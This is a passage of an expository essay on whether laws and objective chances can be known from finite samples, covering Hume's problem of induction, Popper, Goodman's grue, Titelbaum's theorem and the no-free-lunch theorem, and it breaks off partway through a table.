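# Whether Laws and Objective Chances Can Be Known from Finite Observation

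## What it would be to know a law or a chance from a sample

An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general claim, and its premises do not entail its conclusion. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses an example from David Hume. People who have been nourished by bread of a certain appearance conclude that the next similar piece will nourish them too, and that bread of this sort is nourishing in general. Hume argued in 1739 that no reasoning could support such an inference without being circular, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

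Some conclusions that people draw from samples are about laws, such as that all emeralds are green. Others are about objective chances, such as that a certain coin has an even chance of landing heads. Much recent work on these cases is about whether someone who has seen only some of the emeralds, or a limited number of flips, can come to know the general claim, and what that person must already know, assume, or simply be right about to do so.

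### Laws and accidents

Some regularities hold as a matter of natural law and others merely happen to hold. Everyone in a room may be seated, for example, but nobody would call that a law, since someone could have stood up.

A true generalization may not be a law even if it covers the whole universe rather than one room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two statements, that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter. Both are presumably true. A uranium sphere that size is impossible because uranium has a critical mass, and a much smaller lump would already set off a chain reaction. Nothing similar prevents a gold sphere that size from existing; there just isn't one. So the uranium statement arguably expresses a law and the gold statement an accident, though they differ by only one word.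 Philosophers have long disputed what makes the difference, and some deny that there are any laws at all.

The distinction matters for sampling because a sample can raise the probability of a generalisation without providing any information about the cases not yet seen, which is what anyone hoping to learn a law from it wants. The same encyclopedia article discusses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Someone is flipping a fair coin ten times, and the first nine flips have landed heads. The probability that all ten would land heads was 1 in 1,024 before the first flip and is now 1 in 2. But the tenth flip is no more likely to land heads than before. The generalisation has become more probable only because nine of its ten opportunities to fail have passed.

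### Chances, frequencies and credences

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five related concepts of probability, a few of which are easy to confuse when discussing a coin.

A coin's objective chance of landing heads is a property of the physical process of flipping it and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The observed frequency is the share of heads among the flips actually made. The two usually differ, if only slightly. For example, 100 flips of a fair coin give exactly 50 heads only about 8 per cent of the time. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people can have different credences about the same flip if one of them has seen the result.

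Probability can also measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that in a criminal investigation there may be a fact about how strongly the available evidence supports each suspect's guilt, whatever anyone thinks. When philosophers grant that a law is highly probable after many observations, they usually mean either this kind of support or the credence a reasonable person would have.

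According to the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that David Lewis proposed in 1980, someone who knows the chance of an outcome and has no further information about how things turn out should have a credence equal to that chance. Someone with a sample of coin flips has to reason in the other direction, from the observed flips to an unknown chance.

### What a finite sample leaves open

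A general claim entails its instances. If all electrons have negative charge and this particle is an electron, then this particle has negative charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* sets out this deduction and then the reverse inference, from one negatively charged electron to the claim about all of them, which is not a deduction. The same is true of an inference from any number of electrons short of the total. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, even if every observed A is B, some unobserved A may not be. Such inferences are useful for the same reason, since their conclusions go beyond their premises, whereas a deductive argument only draws out what its premises already contain.

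Laws are even harder to know from a sample. If someone inspected every emerald and found them all green, it would follow that all emeralds are green, but not that this is a law, because the colours might have matched by accident. The exception is the crudest version of the view that philosophers associate with Hume, on which a law is just an exceptionless regularity. A sample can still refute a proposed law, since a single blue emerald would show that not all emeralds are green.

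A chance strictly between 0 and 1 does not have even that much contact with the data. Take flips that do not influence one another and that all have the same chance *p* of landing heads. The probability of getting some particular sequence of *n* flips, *k* of them heads, is

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

If a coin's chance of heads, *p*, is more than 0 and less than 1, every finite sequence of flips has a probability above zero, though it can be extremely small. So no run of flips entails that the chance has a given value, and the only values a run can rule out are 0, which one head excludes, and 1, which one tail excludes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times out of 100. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads gives exactly that total about 8 per cent of the time, and a fair coin about 1 per cent of the time. The result favours the biased coin by roughly 7.5 to 1 but is compatible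 with both.

### The emeralds and the bag of coins

Two artificial examples make these points easier to argue about. The first comes from Andrew Bacon's *Inductive Knowledge* (2018). There are exactly 1,000 emeralds, each either green or blue. A person knows this, and knows which stones the emeralds are, but has not yet seen their colours and does not know whether any law fixes them. There may be a law that all emeralds are green, a law that all are blue, or no such law, in which case any pattern of colours is possible. The person then looks at 100 emeralds, and all of them are green.

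The awkward lawless pattern is the fluke, in which all the observed instances agree although no law makes them agree. For example, green emeralds might turn up one after another without any law making them green.

The example depends on our not knowing whether there is a law. If a trustworthy person had told us beforehand that emeralds are either all green by law or all blue by law, observing one emerald would settle which. Bacon thinks that scientists seldom have such assurance, and cites Gregor Mendel's work on peas. When Mendel crossed purebred white-flowered plants with purple-flowered ones, every plant in the next generation had purple flowers. When those plants fertilised themselves, their offspring came out purple or white at random, about three purple to one white. Before the experiments, Mendel had no way of knowing that the first generation would not be mixed like the second, so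 he had to discover that its colour was uniform as well as which colour it was.

In the second example, a person draws a coin without looking from a bag that holds one fair coin and one double-headed coin, then flips it 100 times. Goodman and Salow (2021) call this case "Heading for Heads" in *Knowledge from Probability*, and hold that if anyone can ever gain inductive knowledge of a lawful regularity, it should be possible here. They return to the case in *Epistemology Normalized* (2022), where they stipulate that the coin is double-headed. Such a coin lands heads every time, much as emeralds would all be green if there were a law to that effect. If a fair coin landed heads 100 times, that would be a fluke.

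The bag example has a great advantage over the emeralds because it specifies the probabilities. Each coin has a probability of 1/2 of being drawn. A single tail would show that the coin is fair. The double-headed coin is certain to give 100 heads, and the fair coin has a chance of 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, of doing so. Since the coins were equally likely at the start, 100 heads make the odds 2<sup>100</sup> to 1 that the coin is double-headed. It is hard to think of a real scientific result with better odds. Philosophers have nonetheless built a sceptical puzzle on this example, because a fair coin could still have given all 100 heads.

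### Being in a position to know

Arguments about these examples rely on three pieces of vocabulary, all of which have ordinary uses.

A person is *in a position to know* something if, with what they have, they could form a belief in it that would count as knowledge, whether or not they have formed it. A man who has never wondered whether his desk weighs more than his kettle is in a position to know that it does. Philosophers use the phrase so that merely failing to think about a question does not count as the relevant kind of ignorance.

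An *open possibility* is a situation compatible with everything one is in a position to know. This matches the everyday phrase "for all you know", as Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne define it in *Knowing Against the Odds*: something is true for all you know if you are not in a position to know that it is false. Suppose a woman has left her umbrella at the office, but knows only that it is either there or on the train. It is an open possibility for her that the umbrella is on the train, until a colleague calls to say that it is hanging by her desk. An open possibility can therefore be false, and it can also be very improbable.

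*Closure* is the principle that one is in a position to know whatever follows logically from things one knows, taken together. Someone who knows that the pharmacy shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday is in a position to know that it is shut today. Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, have rejected closure, though it seems obvious. Much of the argument over inductive knowledge depends on whether one accepts it.

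### High probability without knowledge

After 100 heads, the person with the coin might have a high probability that it is double-headed, a justified belief that it is (one held on good grounds), or knowledge that it is, which requires more.

A belief must be true to be knowledge. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow describe Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. He may reasonably conclude that he weighs about 175 pounds. If the scale is badly off and he really weighs 190, his belief may still be justified, but it isn't knowledge because it is false.

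A true belief held on good grounds can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone reads ten past three on a clock that usually keeps good time, and believes it, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and rests on ordinary grounds, but the person is right by luck and does not know the time.

The same situation can arise with the emeralds if all 1,000 are green by fluke and somebody has seen 100 of them. This person correctly expects the next one to be green, but it could easily have been blue, so Bacon holds that the person is in no position to know its colour. A second person has seen exactly the same thing in a world where emeralds are green by law. On the usual probabilistic account of rational belief, the two should be equally confident, because they have the same evidence. But if inductive knowledge is possible at all, the second person may have it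 and the first does not, so having it depends in part on whether there is a law.

Lotteries make it hard to maintain that knowledge is simply true belief with a high enough probability. Gilbert Harman remarks in *Knowledge and Probability* that a man may give more than a .99 probability to each entrant's losing a fair lottery without believing of each entrant that they will lose, which would be inconsistent. Suppose that ticket 417 is going to win a lottery of 1,000 tickets. For each of the other 999 tickets, it is true and 99.9 per cent probable that it will lose. If true belief with that probability were enough for knowledge, a person could know all 999 of these facts before the draw and, by closure, be in a position to know that ticket 417 will win. Bacon notes that a threshold account gives its holders a principled reason to abandon closure, but doubts that it is plausible as an account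 of knowledge. The weaker claim that knowledge *requires* high probability is compatible with closure and escapes the problem.

One can therefore consistently say that the coin is almost certainly double-headed and deny that anyone knows it. According to Goodman and Salow, many philosophers take this view of induction in general and think that high probability is the best one can get. They quote the earlier philosopher Nelson Goodman, who wrote in 1955 that the real problem of induction could not be one of "attaining unattainable knowledge".

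John Norton, in *Inductive Fallibilism*, proposes to change the definition instead. Scientific knowledge would consist of contingent propositions (those that could have been false) with strong inductive support from experience, whether or not they are true. His reason is that what people have called scientific knowledge has always included some falsehoods, and no doubt still does. That is a good reason for modesty about any particular claim to know, but a weaker one for dropping the requirement of truth, since people can also be wrong about whether they know something. The new definition also has the odd consequence that someone who had seen enough green emeralds by fluke could have scientific knowledge of a law that did not exist.

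Dorr and colleagues consider a leaf on a maple that sheds all its leaves every winter. Some philosophers deny that anyone now knows that the leaf will be gone by February. To make this denial easier to accept, they often add that people do know that the leaf has a very high *chance* of being gone. But that is a claim to know an objective chance, and people learn such chances by observing leaves. If no sample can give knowledge of a chance, these philosophers can't soften their denial in this way.

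A more thorough sceptic can appeal instead to high probability given the evidence, which requires no known chances but does require prior probabilities. In the coin example, these came from the set-up, a blind draw from a bag containing one coin of each kind. The emerald example does not specify how probable it was, before anyone looked, that there would be a law.

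## Hume's argument that no sample justifies a conclusion about the unobserved

Observing a hundred green emeralds does not entail that the next emerald will be green. On the usual reading, David Hume argued that these observations also do not make a green one likely, or even give anyone a good reason to expect it. If his argument works, observed cases give nobody any reason to believe anything about unobserved ones.

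Hume published the argument in 1739, in the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* titled "Of the inference from the impression to the idea", and rewrote it for *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

### The dilemma

We can see the colour and consistency of bread but not what makes it nourishing, yet we expect the next similar loaf to nourish us. In the *Enquiry*, Hume distinguishes the proposition that such an object has always had such an effect from the proposition that objects similar in appearance will have similar effects. He grants that people always infer the second from the first, and is even willing to grant that they do so justly, but he asks what reasoning connects them.

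If any reasoning took us from observed cases to unobserved ones, Hume thinks, it would have to rely on the principle that instances we have not experienced resemble those we have. Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle. Hume then looks for an argument for it and recognises only two kinds of argument. Demonstrative reasoning is found in mathematics, where denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. Probable reasoning concerns matters of fact, as when a man gets a letter from a friend in France and concludes that the friend is there.

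Demonstration cannot establish the uniformity principle because we can conceive, without contradiction, of nature changing its course. We can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt, or trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Probable reasoning cannot establish it either, because all such reasoning already treats observed cases as a guide to unobserved ones. Arguing that nature will be uniform because it always has been would assume the point at issue.

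Henderson reconstructs the argument as a series of premises and conclusions, which come to roughly this:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
2. An inductive inference presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only a claim whose denial is a contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction.
5. So no demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle (from 3 and 4).
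6. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that very principle.
7. No argument can establish what it presupposes.
8. So no probable argument establishes the uniformity principle (from 6 and 7).
9. So no argument establishes it (from 1, 5 and 8).
10. If no argument establishes what an inference presupposes, no chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion.
11. So no chain of reasoning leads from the premises of an inductive inference to its conclusion (from 2, 9 and 10).
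12. An inference with no such chain of reasoning behind it is not justified.
13. So inductive inferences are not justified (from 11 and 12).

If "demonstrative" just meant "deductive", step 3 would be false, because a deductive argument whose premises could have been false can have a conclusion that could have been false too. Henderson therefore takes demonstrative reasoning to be reasoning that makes no appeal to observation. Immanuel Kant rejected step 3 even under this definition. He held that we can know some things without appeal to observation even though denying them involves no contradiction, and that the concept of causation is among the preconditions of having any experience.

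In the *Treatise*, Hume considers the objection that past experience shows bread has a *power* to nourish, and that a power will go on producing its effect. He allows this for the sake of argument, but replies that past experience could show at most that the loaves already eaten had the power at that time. Concluding that the next similar-looking loaf has this power requires another inference of the same kind, and any further appeal to experience will raise the same question, without end.

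The *Enquiry* adds an argument about sample size. Hume thinks that if reason produced these conclusions, it would produce them as readily from one instance as from a hundred exactly like it. But nobody relies on one trial as firmly as on many. Hume says he cannot find or even imagine reasoning whose conclusion depends on the number of instances, but the bag of coins is an example, since each further head doubles the odds that the coin is double-headed. In *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, Millican says Hume leaves a major gap by never considering whether mathematical probability, starting from a priori principles, could give induction a rational foundation. Millican also thinks it highly questionable that it could. The coin calculation works because the person knows from experience what was in the bag.

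### What Hume concluded

Hume did not conclude that people should stop making inductive inferences. He writes in the *Enquiry* that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He asks where this authority comes from, and his "sceptical solution" is that it comes from custom or habit. After we have found flame and heat together many times, seeing a flame makes us expect heat. The *Treatise* compares this to hearing a familiar word, which brings its meaning to mind before we can reflect on how people have used it.

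Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hume's argument is. Henderson reports that Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as doing cognitive psychology. On their reading, the argument ends at step 11, with a claim about which mental process produces our expectations, and the steps about justification are a later addition. Others think Hume was attacking only the rationalists of his day, who believed that some inductive arguments were demonstrative. But it is hard to explain on that reading why he spent half of the argument on probable reasoning, which he would not have needed in order to answer those rationalists.

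Millican defends a more sceptical reading that still leaves room for Hume's enthusiasm for science. He thinks Hume's target was John Locke's view that reasoning, including probable reasoning, is a kind of perception in which the mind sees how one idea connects with another. On this reading, Hume argues that we never perceive any connection, even a probable one, between the bread we have eaten and the bread we have not. We can still make a modest search for order in experience, guided by custom. This reading fits the texts well, since Hume also gives rules for judging causes and effects, which would be odd if he thought all such judgements equally bad.

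The word "knowledge" adds to the confusion because Hume's standard for it is stricter than the ordinary one. In the *Treatise* he says that an inference from cause to effect would amount to knowledge only if we could not conceive of things being different. Inductive conclusions plainly fail that standard. Nelson Goodman treats the matter as settled in his remark about "unattainable knowledge", and he moved on to ask which inductive inferences are good. But people ordinarily claim to know many things that they can conceive to be false, such as where they left the car. The argument threatens ordinary knowledge only if it establishes the conclusion about justification in step 13 and knowledge requires the sort of justification that step 12 describes.

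If custom alone leads us from samples to conclusions about the unobserved, a person can learn from a sample without first knowing or assuming that nature is uniform. The person needs only habits that happen to suit the world. Hume noticed that our habits do, and called this a kind of "pre-established harmony". He also suspected that instinct errs less here than our slow reasoning would.

### Popper: conjecture without induction

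Karl Popper thought Hume's problem could not be solved, but he denied that it mattered to science because he thought science makes no inductive inferences. On his account, scientists propose bold conjectures, deduce predictions from them, and reject the conjectures whose predictions fail. The rejection is deductive, because a conjecture that entails a false prediction must itself be false. Observing a hundred green emeralds does not refute the conjecture that all emeralds are green, but on Popper's account it does not support the conjecture either.

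When an engineer must choose between a cable made of a steel that has held in thousands of tests and one made of a new alloy that nobody has ever loaded, refutation alone gives no reason to prefer either. Neither cable has failed a test, since nobody has tested the alloy. The engineer will choose the steel, and the obvious reason is that it held before. Henderson, who traces the objection to Wesley Salmon, concludes that deduction alone probably cannot account for scientific method.

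Popper described theories that have stood up to testing as better "corroborated". But if corroboration is only a record of past tests, it gives the engineer no reason to expect anything of the next cable. If it does give such a reason, it is inductive support under another name. It is hard to see a third option.

Popper's method also has trouble with objective chances. No run of flips can strictly refute the claim that a coin is fair, because a fair coin could produce any run. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. That is sensible, and roughly what statisticians do, but such a refutation is not a deduction.

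### Does every inductive inference presuppose the same thing?

Most other replies to Hume reject one of the steps, and the uniformity principle is easy to attack. If it means that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in every respect, it is false. Henderson's example is a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next. If the principle means only that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in some respects, it is too weak to support any particular prediction. Goodman's riddle about the invented colour word "grue" relies on this vagueness.

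According to Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, Hume also made a logical mistake. Even if every inductive inference presupposes something, it does not follow that they all presuppose the same thing, just as the fact that every letter has an author does not imply that one author wrote them all. Someone who expects the next loaf to be nourishing may rely on some fact about grain and digestion, while someone who expects the next emerald to be green may rely on some fact about minerals. Neither has to take a view on whether nature in general is uniform.

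This removes the circularity in steps 6 to 8, because an argument for the claim about grain can rest on a different presupposition. But that presupposition also needs support, presumably from another inductive inference, which starts a regress. Philosophers disagree about how much this helps. Sober thought that the sceptical conclusion largely survives. Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, and John Norton argues that the regress ends harmlessly. Hume himself used a regress in his reply about the power of bread. Unless Norton is right that the regress ends, the sceptical argument is nearly as strong without the circle.

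The sceptic does not strictly need the uniformity principle. Henderson points out that the dilemma applies directly to the claim that the next loaf will be nourishing. Denying that claim is not a contradiction, and any argument for it from experience will be an inductive inference of the kind under suspicion. But the charge of circularity then holds only if inductive inferences have something in common, such as a shared rule.

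### Does a presupposition need support first?

Jackson (2019), in *How to Solve Hume's Problem of Induction*, also finds it implausible that inductive reasoning presupposes that the future resembles the past. He thinks the most plausible claim of this kind is much narrower, namely that reasoning from evidence *E* to a hypothesis *H* presupposes that if *E*, then *H*. Someone who concludes from 100 green emeralds that the next one will be green presupposes that if the first 100 are green, the next one is too. It would be very strange to draw that conclusion while rejecting this conditional.

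A sceptic could now demand a justification for the conditional before anyone uses it, and the dilemma would start again. Jackson formulates a sceptical argument from the narrower premise and rejects it. His reply depends on a psychological explanation of how people judge that if *E* then *H* without realising that they have thereby settled the matter. This would explain why the conditional looks like an undefended prior assumption, even though judging it to be true is part of the inductive reasoning. The sceptic can still ask whether that judgement was reasonable, but can no longer object that the reasoner left out an earlier step.

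Other philosophers accept that there are background assumptions but deny that we need arguments for them. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared certain basic principles to hinges on which enquiry turns. Crispin Wright (2004) developed the idea into a theory of entitlement, on which we have a right to rely on the uniformity principle without basing our belief in it on an argument. Salmon complained that unjustified postulates in general make scientific method "a matter of faith".

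Ordinary cases give Wright's side some support. Someone who reads the time from a clock assumes that it is running. That assumption must be true for them to know the time, but they don't seem to need to check it first. The comparison is imperfect because someone who doubts a clock can check it against another one, while we have no independent method for checking induction as a whole.

P. F. Strawson rejected step 12 more directly. He held that calling an inductive conclusion reasonable just means that it meets our usual standards of evidence, such as having many favourable instances from varied circumstances. We can ask whether a particular act is legal, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law of the land as a whole is legal, and Strawson thought the same was true of asking whether induction as a whole is justified. Laurence BonJour objects that a justified belief should be one that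 we have reason to think is likely to be true, and that meeting our standards does not guarantee this. Strawson conceded that whether induction will go on succeeding is a separate, factual question, which matters more to anyone who hopes to know the colour of the next emerald.

### The problem of the problem of induction

With so many premises in doubt, there may be no good sceptical argument here. White (2015) begins *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* by remarking that to solve the problem we had better know what it is. He finds some formulations "underwhelming" because they depend on assumptions that do not survive much scrutiny.

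The version he thinks may be the most disturbing concerns reliability and does not use the uniformity principle. On this version, we could not be justified in taking our inductive methods to be reliable, either independently of using them or by using them. Reaching scepticism from there requires a principle connecting a method's reliability with the beliefs it produces. Cariani (2015), in *Some Questions About the Problem of the Problem of Induction*, a reply to White, states the principle: if a person considers whether the methods that led her to a belief are reliable, and she is not justified in believing that they are, then she is not justified in the belief.

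This argument is better than the one in the thirteen steps because it does not depend on all inductive inferences sharing a presupposition about nature, and it requires no justification from people who have never considered the question. But the second feature awkwardly suggests that a baker might be justified in expecting bread to be nourishing until a philosopher asked about the baker's methods.

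White tries to answer Hume's argument by showing that we can have reason to trust induction independently of using it. Barnett and Li describe his approach in *Fool Me Once*. Apprentice demons must design a world in which induction goes wrong. In a simple version, they control a single sequence of 0s and 1s, such as whether the sun rises on each day. An inductive reasoner will predict a string of 0s or an alternating string very well. If the sequence has no pattern, the reasoner will make no predictions and therefore no mistakes. The demons have to build up patterns and then break them, without the breaks forming a pattern of their own. Very few sequences do this. So if we treat every possible sequence as equally probable, as the principle of indifference recommends when we have no reason to favour any of them, induction seems more likely to do well than badly.

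Barnett and Li show that White's reasoning is mistaken. After any initial run of digits, as many of the possible sequences continue with a 0 as with a 1. So if all sequences are equally probable, every prediction of the next digit has an even chance of being right, whatever method produced it. If White's reasoning worked, one could use induction to make money at a fair roulette wheel with equal numbers of red and black slots.

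Consider a method that predicts 0 until a 1 appears and then makes no more predictions. It gains a point for each correct prediction and loses one for each mistake. The method is appealing because it makes at most one mistake and scores very well on a long run of 0s, but its scores over all possible sequences of a given length add up to zero. Of the eight sequences of length three, the four that begin with 1 score −1 each, the two that begin with 01 score 0, 001 scores 1, and 000 scores 3. Induction also tends to stop making predictions after it has failed, so few sequences thwart it badly. But many thwart it slightly, and these cancel out the few on which it does very well.

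## Why the data alone favour no continuation

Every set of observations fits many patterns, and they cannot all continue. So even if somebody answered Hume by showing that we may expect patterns in our observations to continue, we still would not know what to predict.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small numerical example. An unknown rule takes any whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. We learn that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0? Most people will guess 0, on the hypothesis that the rule returns whatever number it receives. But consider the rule

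*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11),

where we count round a clock with 19 hours, so that 19 is the same as 0. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this rule fits the three observations just as well, and it returns 9 for 0. Altogether 19<sup>16</sup> rules fit them, about 288 quintillion, and the same number of these rules lead to each of the 19 possible answers for 0. If the numbers had no upper limit, infinitely many rules would fit, since we could multiply the product by any whole number we liked.

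The advice to search a small family of rules gives us no reason to reject the second rule, though it is natural to complain that it is complicated and was rigged to fit. Statisticians distrust rules from very large families because such a family will probably contain something that fits the data by accident. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that each of the two rules belongs to a family of only 361. The first family contains the rules of the form *ax* + *b*, and the second contains those of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. Searching the first family works well if the first rule is true and badly if the second is, and the reverse holds for searching the second family.

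### Grue

Nelson Goodman made the point with emeralds. In Bacon's example of 1,000 emeralds, someone has observed 100 and found them all green. We can call an emerald *grue* if it is one of the 100 observed and is green, or one of the 900 unobserved and is blue. (Goodman's original definition depends on whether anyone examines the emerald before a certain time.) Each grue emerald is an ordinary green or blue stone that does not change colour.

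All 100 observed emeralds are green, and all 100 are also grue. Suppose we follow the rule that if we have observed many Fs and all of them were G, we may conclude that all Fs are G. We may then conclude both that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the other 900 are blue. Roberts (2014) notes in *Again With the Grue!* that the example is unfortunate, since emeralds are green by definition, but the problem doesn't depend on emeralds or colours. We could define a word like "grue" for any subject, so the rule leads to inconsistent conclusions about everything.

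"Grue" looks like a trick because its definition mentions observation and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman answered by introducing a second word, *bleen*, for things that are observed and blue, or unobserved and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved". So whether a word's definition mentions observation depends on the vocabulary one starts from.

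We also do not avoid complicated words in general. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, mentions that he lived at three addresses during graduate school. The phrase "at home" therefore referred to different places at different times, but anyone could safely have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day. For centuries, followers of Aristotle held that lifeless things naturally move in a straight line below the moon and in a circle above it. Physicists had to do a great deal of work to find out that this was wrong.

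### Would the emerald have been green anyway?

In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson replied to Goodman using the common belief that observing an emerald does not affect its colour. If nobody had observed a particular emerald in our sample, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, because an unobserved green emerald is bleen. On Jackson's account, we may extend a property from observed cases to unobserved ones only if we know that the observed cases would have had the property even if nobody had observed them.

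This requirement is sensible even apart from grue. Someone who opens packets of photographic paper in a lit room will find that every sheet goes dark, but should not conclude that the sheets in unopened packets are dark too.

Warren (2021) defends replies of this kind in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*. The replies differ in how much they require. Jackson requires us to know that the emerald would have been green anyway, Samir Okasha requires only that we believe it, and Peter Godfrey-Smith requires only that it be true. On Okasha's version, a person with the opposite belief could reasonably conclude that all emeralds are grue.

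But a believer in grue can make the opposite claim, that this emerald would have been grue anyway and would therefore have been blue if nobody had observed it. Adina Roskies objects that any route to knowing Jackson's claim begs the question against such a person. Warren replies that this is no longer a dispute about definitions, because the believer in grue has to think that a stone's colour depends on whether someone has looked at it, which conflicts with what we know about physics, chemistry and optics. We are entitled to use that knowledge when somebody proposes a new word.

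This seems right as a defence of a jeweller, who already knows a lot about stones. It is less helpful for explaining how anyone could learn such things, because people also learned physics and chemistry from finite samples, and grue-like theories fit those samples too. Warren agrees that this background knowledge eventually needs an explanation, and thinks that reasoning about which theory best explains our observations can provide one. But we need some idea of what makes an explanation good before the observations can help us choose between theories.

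### Titelbaum's theorem

Titelbaum has proved that this is true of every method. Goodman had examined only a handful of his contemporaries' theories, whereas Titelbaum's theorem concerns any relation of *evidential favouring*, which holds when a body of evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Evidence can't favour each of two hypotheses over the other. Titelbaum adds two further conditions:

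- *Substantivity.* The relation holds in at least some cases where the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent, so that any combination of them could be true. Without this condition, evidence would hardly ever tell us anything beyond what it entails.
- *Identical treatment of predicates.* A predicate is a word for a property. Suppose that swapping some predicates turns the first hypothesis into the second and the second into the first, but leaves the evidence as it was. Then the evidence favours neither.

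The theorem is that no relation satisfies both conditions. The proof shows how to construct a vocabulary in which the swap is possible. A simplified version of one of Titelbaum's examples illustrates the idea. Someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 10, and we learn that it is no higher than 5. This seems to favour the hypothesis that the number is odd over the hypothesis that it is from 4 to 7, because three of the remaining numbers are odd and only two are in that range.

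We can treat 4 as two possibilities, a 4 picked on a rainy day and a 4 picked on a dry day. We can then pair 1 and 3 with the two kinds of 4, and 9 with 6. We can choose basic predicates so that swapping two of them exchanges the members of each pair and leaves 2, 5 and 7 unchanged. The swap turns the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 into the numbers from 4 to 7, and vice versa. The evidence stays the same, because the swap turns every low number into a low number. So a method that treats all predicates alike cannot take the evidence to favour odd numbers over numbers from 4 to 7.

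This is a silly way to divide up the possibilities, but we thought so before we learned anything about the number.

Some philosophers respond that certain properties, such as being green, are *natural*, meaning they mark real divisions in the world, and that what evidence favours depends on them. Titelbaum is willing to grant this, but asks how we find out which properties are natural. If we learn this from evidence, we must already know what that evidence favours, which requires knowing which properties are natural. Chemists in the late eighteenth century faced this problem when they had to decide whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" picked out something real, and it did not help that "phlogiston" was the older word.

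Perhaps we know which properties to favour without any evidence. Titelbaum cannot rule this out, but says that nobody has offered a serious account of how we do it. Or perhaps we don't need to know, and people reason well as long as the properties they favour are in fact the natural ones. Titelbaum finds this hard to believe because the Copernicans, for example, could tell that their evidence favoured a sun-centred system despite their serious misconceptions about the basic categories of astronomy.

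He prefers to say that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to something about the person, such as their language or their prior. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence may reasonably reach different conclusions. It is then hard to see what mistake a lifelong speaker of the grue language would make by expecting blue emeralds.

### Treating every sequence as equally probable

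Someone who wants to avoid favouring any property might give every possible sequence of colours the same prior probability. White's defence of induction failed on this assumption, and a short calculation with emeralds shows why. Suppose there are 101 of them, each green or blue. There are 2<sup>101</sup> possible sequences, so each has a prior probability of 1/2<sup>101</sup>. Only two of them begin with 100 greens, one ending in green and the other in blue. The probability that the last emerald is green, given that the first 100 were, is therefore

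(1/2<sup>101</sup>) ÷ (2/2<sup>101</sup>) = 1/2.

The answer is the same for a run of any length, and also if the first 100 emeralds were all blue or a mixture, because two sequences always remain possible.

Rudolf Carnap, who spent decades trying to construct a logic of induction, knew this result. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he considers a measure that gives equal weight to every complete description of which individuals have which properties. He traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein and admits that it looks natural, but rejects it because using it would amount to adopting the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

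Carnap proposed a different measure, which gives equal weight to each possible *number* of green emeralds and allows learning. He thought that only its consequences, not the simplicity of its definition, could justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he regarded the choice between "green" and "grue" as part of choosing a language to reason in. So he did not expect the data to determine the choice of measure or of language.

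Giving every sequence the same probability commits a person to very firm opinions, though it may look like a way of admitting ignorance. It leads to the same predictions as being certain that someone tossed a fair coin to settle the colour of each emerald. A person who starts this way, examines 100 of 1,000 emeralds and finds them all green must be more than 99 per cent confident that between 405 and 495 of the other 900 are green. They must give all the emeralds being green a probability of 1 in 2<sup>900</sup>. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, report Gerhard Schurz's conclusion that people who adopt such a prior are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

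### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved results that extend this reasoning to supervised machine learning, in which a program receives examples with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of new examples. In the simplest version there are finitely many possible inputs, each has one of two labels, and the program has seen the labels of some of them. Every learning algorithm then has an average error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs it has not seen, if we give every possible labelling of the inputs equal weight.

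Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Assume each kind is always tasty (T) or always nasty (N). Suppose someone has tried five kinds and liked them all. The other three kinds can turn out in 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 ways. The table gives the number of correct predictions for someone who expects the pattern to continue (TTT), someone who expects it to reverse (NNN), and someone who predicts TNT for no particular reason.

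| How the three untried kinds turn out | Correct if one predicts TTT | Correct if one predicts NNN | Correct if one predicts TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 0 |
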